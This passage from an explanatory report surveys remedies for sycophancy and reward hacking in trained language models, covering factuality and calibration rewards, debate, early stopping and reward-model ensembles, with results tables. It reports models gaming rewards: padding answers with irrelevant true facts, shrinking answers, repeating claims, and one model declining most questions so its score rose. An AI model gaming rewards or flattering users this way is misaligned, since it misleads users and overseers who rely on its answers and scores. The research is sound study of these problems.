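| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

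The reward for precision and detail produced the best precision but the least helpful answers, because the model padded them with true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the judge corrected this but slightly lowered precision. It also brought a kind of preference rating back into the reward, and LLM judges can favour agreement too, for example when their grading instructions value social harmony.

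### Do the factuality gains hold up?

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five factuality methods, including FLAME and Meta's, but could not fully reproduce any of them. FLAME improved precision on biographies, but its answers won only 37.7% of comparisons with those of an ordinarily trained model, compared with 51.2% in the original study. With Meta's reward, precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, while supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per answer.

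The researchers then trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each method. None substantially improved on the untrained model. One method, FAITH, had the highest precision on biographies, but only because its answers had shrunk to a sentence or less, with an average of 0.4 supported claims each. The model released by the developers of another method, KnowRL, declined to answer most questions on one test, and its score rose because the scoring ignored refusals.

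This is weak evidence against Meta's result, because Amatya and colleagues could run only a tenth of the original training, adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and trained each model only once. The study is stronger evidence that the scores depend on how facts are checked. Checking biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points, more than any method changed it.

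Two of the researchers also checked 300 claims by hand. On the claims where they agreed, the automatic checker was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward based on this checker would therefore often penalise true claims, and a model might learn to stick to facts that are easy to find online.

Newer methods try to close particular loopholes. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) rewards answers for covering a list of points prepared for each question, so that a model can't earn a high reward by saying little. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model whose developers worried that a penalty on the share of false claims would invite reward hacking, because the model could lower that share by repeating true claims. They therefore group claims with the same meaning and count each group once. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds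 a penalty for length and a score from a preference reward model, which keeps answers readable but makes the reward depend on raters' tastes again.

### Paying for calibrated confidence

Kalai and colleagues' penalty for errors discourages guessing below a fixed level of confidence. Damani and colleagues instead ask the model to state its confidence, and include that number in the reward:

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

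Correctness is 1 or 0, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. If the model is right with probability p and states a confidence of q, its average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

When an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. The first term is largest when the model picks the answer most likely to be right. The second is the penalty for inaccurate confidence, and it is smallest when the stated confidence matches the actual chance of being right. The model therefore can't earn more on average by choosing a worse answer just to make its confidence easier to judge.

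Not every penalty for bad calibration has this property. Suppose the reward replaces the squared error with the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result. A model that has a 60% chance of being correct and states 60% confidence then earns 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. It could earn 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

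| | Correctness reward | Correctness and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, with little change in accuracy. On the other datasets, it cut the error by more than half, but the error was still high, so a stated confidence of 80% could be far off on an unfamiliar subject. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

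Responses also became longer, averaging 249 tokens instead of 92, because the model reasoned about its uncertainty before stating a number. When the researchers told it to skip that reasoning, responses averaged 113 tokens and the error rose only to 0.09. Without the new reward, asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty barely helped, and its error was still 0.34.

Later work points to two obstacles during training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that when a model is overconfident, and its confidence tends to be higher on right answers, the quickest way to raise accuracy also makes calibration worse. The two goals can therefore conflict during training even if the best final model achieves both. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model learns only from the confidence levels it outputs.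 If it nearly always outputs 95%, training has few chances to reward it for outputting 60%.

This method also requires developers to know the right answers in advance. It can teach a model to express doubt about facts they can check, but the habit may not carry over to questions that nobody can settle.

### Debate between two models

When raters cannot check an answer alone, a second model can point out its flaws. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of a model argued for opposite answers to a question about a science-fiction story. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, but the judge could not read it. A program marked each quotation that matched the text, and the judge chose an answer after three rounds.

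The researchers compared debate with two alternatives. In one, the judge saw only the question and the two possible answers. In the other, the judge questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| What the judge had to go on | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and possible answers only | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
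| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive, mostly by best-of-N sampling, in which another model picked the arguments most likely to convince the judge. In debates, this made the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, more accurate, because the added persuasiveness helped debaters more when they defended the right answer. With a single adviser, the judge became less accurate. Pressure to persuade can therefore help or harm truth, depending on whether someone has an incentive to expose errors. Ordinary ratings resemble the single-adviser case, since nobody is there to challenge the answer.

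The test conditions favoured debate. Each question had one clearly right answer, which the story contained, and the judges knew they could trust the marked quotations. Many real disputes are about which sources to believe or how to weigh conflicting evidence, and a quotation checker is less useful for those. Khan and colleagues also selected arguments during the debates and did not train the debaters, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if models spend a long time learning to persuade a particular judge.

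Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment used debate training, which reduces reward hacking, according to the study's title. In the version without debate, the judge was easier to mislead when it saw two solutions side by side, so presenting alternatives isn't enough. Someone has to find the errors and explain them in a way the judge can follow. But debate training still rewards a proxy, winning the argument, and a debater can win with a false objection if the judge can't see through it.

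### Less optimisation and more reward models

Developers can also keep the ratings but optimise less strongly for them, by stopping training early, penalising distance from the starting model more heavily or choosing from fewer candidate responses.

Stopping too soon may sacrifice little. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-N sampling, the gold score makes three-quarters of its maximum gain in half the distance to its peak, and falls back to the same level at one and a half times the distance to the peak. A developer who stops early therefore loses no more than one who overshoots by the same amount, and stays closer to the original model.

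The proxy score doesn't show where the peak is, so developers need a separate measure, such as expert fact-checks of a sample of answers. If they repeatedly use that measure to choose a stopping point, it becomes a target too.

Lower pressure also does not remove a bias that was in the ratings from the start. In the earlier example, where agreement doubled from 20% to 40%, agreement would rise only to 23% if β were cut from 1 to 0.2. That change would still be in the wrong direction, and the useful effects of training would shrink too.

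A reward-model ensemble is a group of reward models, usually trained from different random starting points or on different samples of the ratings. The developer can use their average score or, more cautiously, the lowest one. Suppose three reward models score a sensible answer 2.0, 1.8 and 2.1, and a strange one 6.0, 0.5 and 0.3. The strange answer has the higher average, 2.27 to 1.97, but the sensible answer has the higher minimum, 1.8 to 0.3. Using the minimum protects against errors in which only one model scores an answer too high. It might have caught the sentence about tornadoes in Gao and colleagues' riddle example.

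An ensemble does not help when all its models have learned the same mistake. If raters liked a flattering falsehood, the three models might score it 2.6, 2.4 and 2.5, and the falsehood would beat the sensible answer on either measure. An ensemble can correct errors in learning the raters' preferences, but not errors in the preferences themselves. It also multiplies the compute needed to train and run the reward model.

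### Comparing the remedies

The remedies differ most in whether they add information that the raters didn't have. Hindsight ratings, factuality rewards, calibration rewards and checkable rewards all add it, and applying the agreement penalty requires such information to identify which beliefs are false. Debate brings out information that the models already have. The Bayesian Truth Serum, early stopping and ensembles add no information about the world, so they can't correct a misconception that the model and the raters share.

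| Remedy | Main result | Cost or requirement | New proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement penalty | Proof that it stops RLHF from increasing sycophancy, not yet tested in training | A reliable detector, and knowledge of which beliefs are false | Whatever the detector counts as agreement |
| Hindsight ratings | Regret rate of 23%, compared with 64% for immediate ratings | A simulation of what happens next | Satisfaction with the outcomes shown |
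| Bayesian Truth Serum | Changed answers under pressure fell from 23% to 4% in one model | About 80 times the computation of a simpler method, and a risk of collapse onto one answer | How surprisingly common an answer is |
| Checkable rewards | Accuracy on mathematics rose from 56% to 73% | A known solution or good tests, and a risk of overconfidence | Passing the check |
| Factuality rewards | Precision rose from 45% to 68%, but a smaller reproduction found little gain | A search for evidence on every claim | Claims that the checker accepts |
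| Calibration rewards | Calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a correctness reward | Known answers, and longer responses | Accurate confidence on the training questions |
| Debate | Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% unaided | More reading, and evidence that the judge can trust | Winning the argument |
| Less optimisation | Avoids the later decline seen in gold-model experiments | Some lost improvement, and a separate measure of quality | The original reward, pursued less far |
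| Reward-model ensembles | Can catch errors that only some reward models make | Several reward models | Whatever the reward models agree on |
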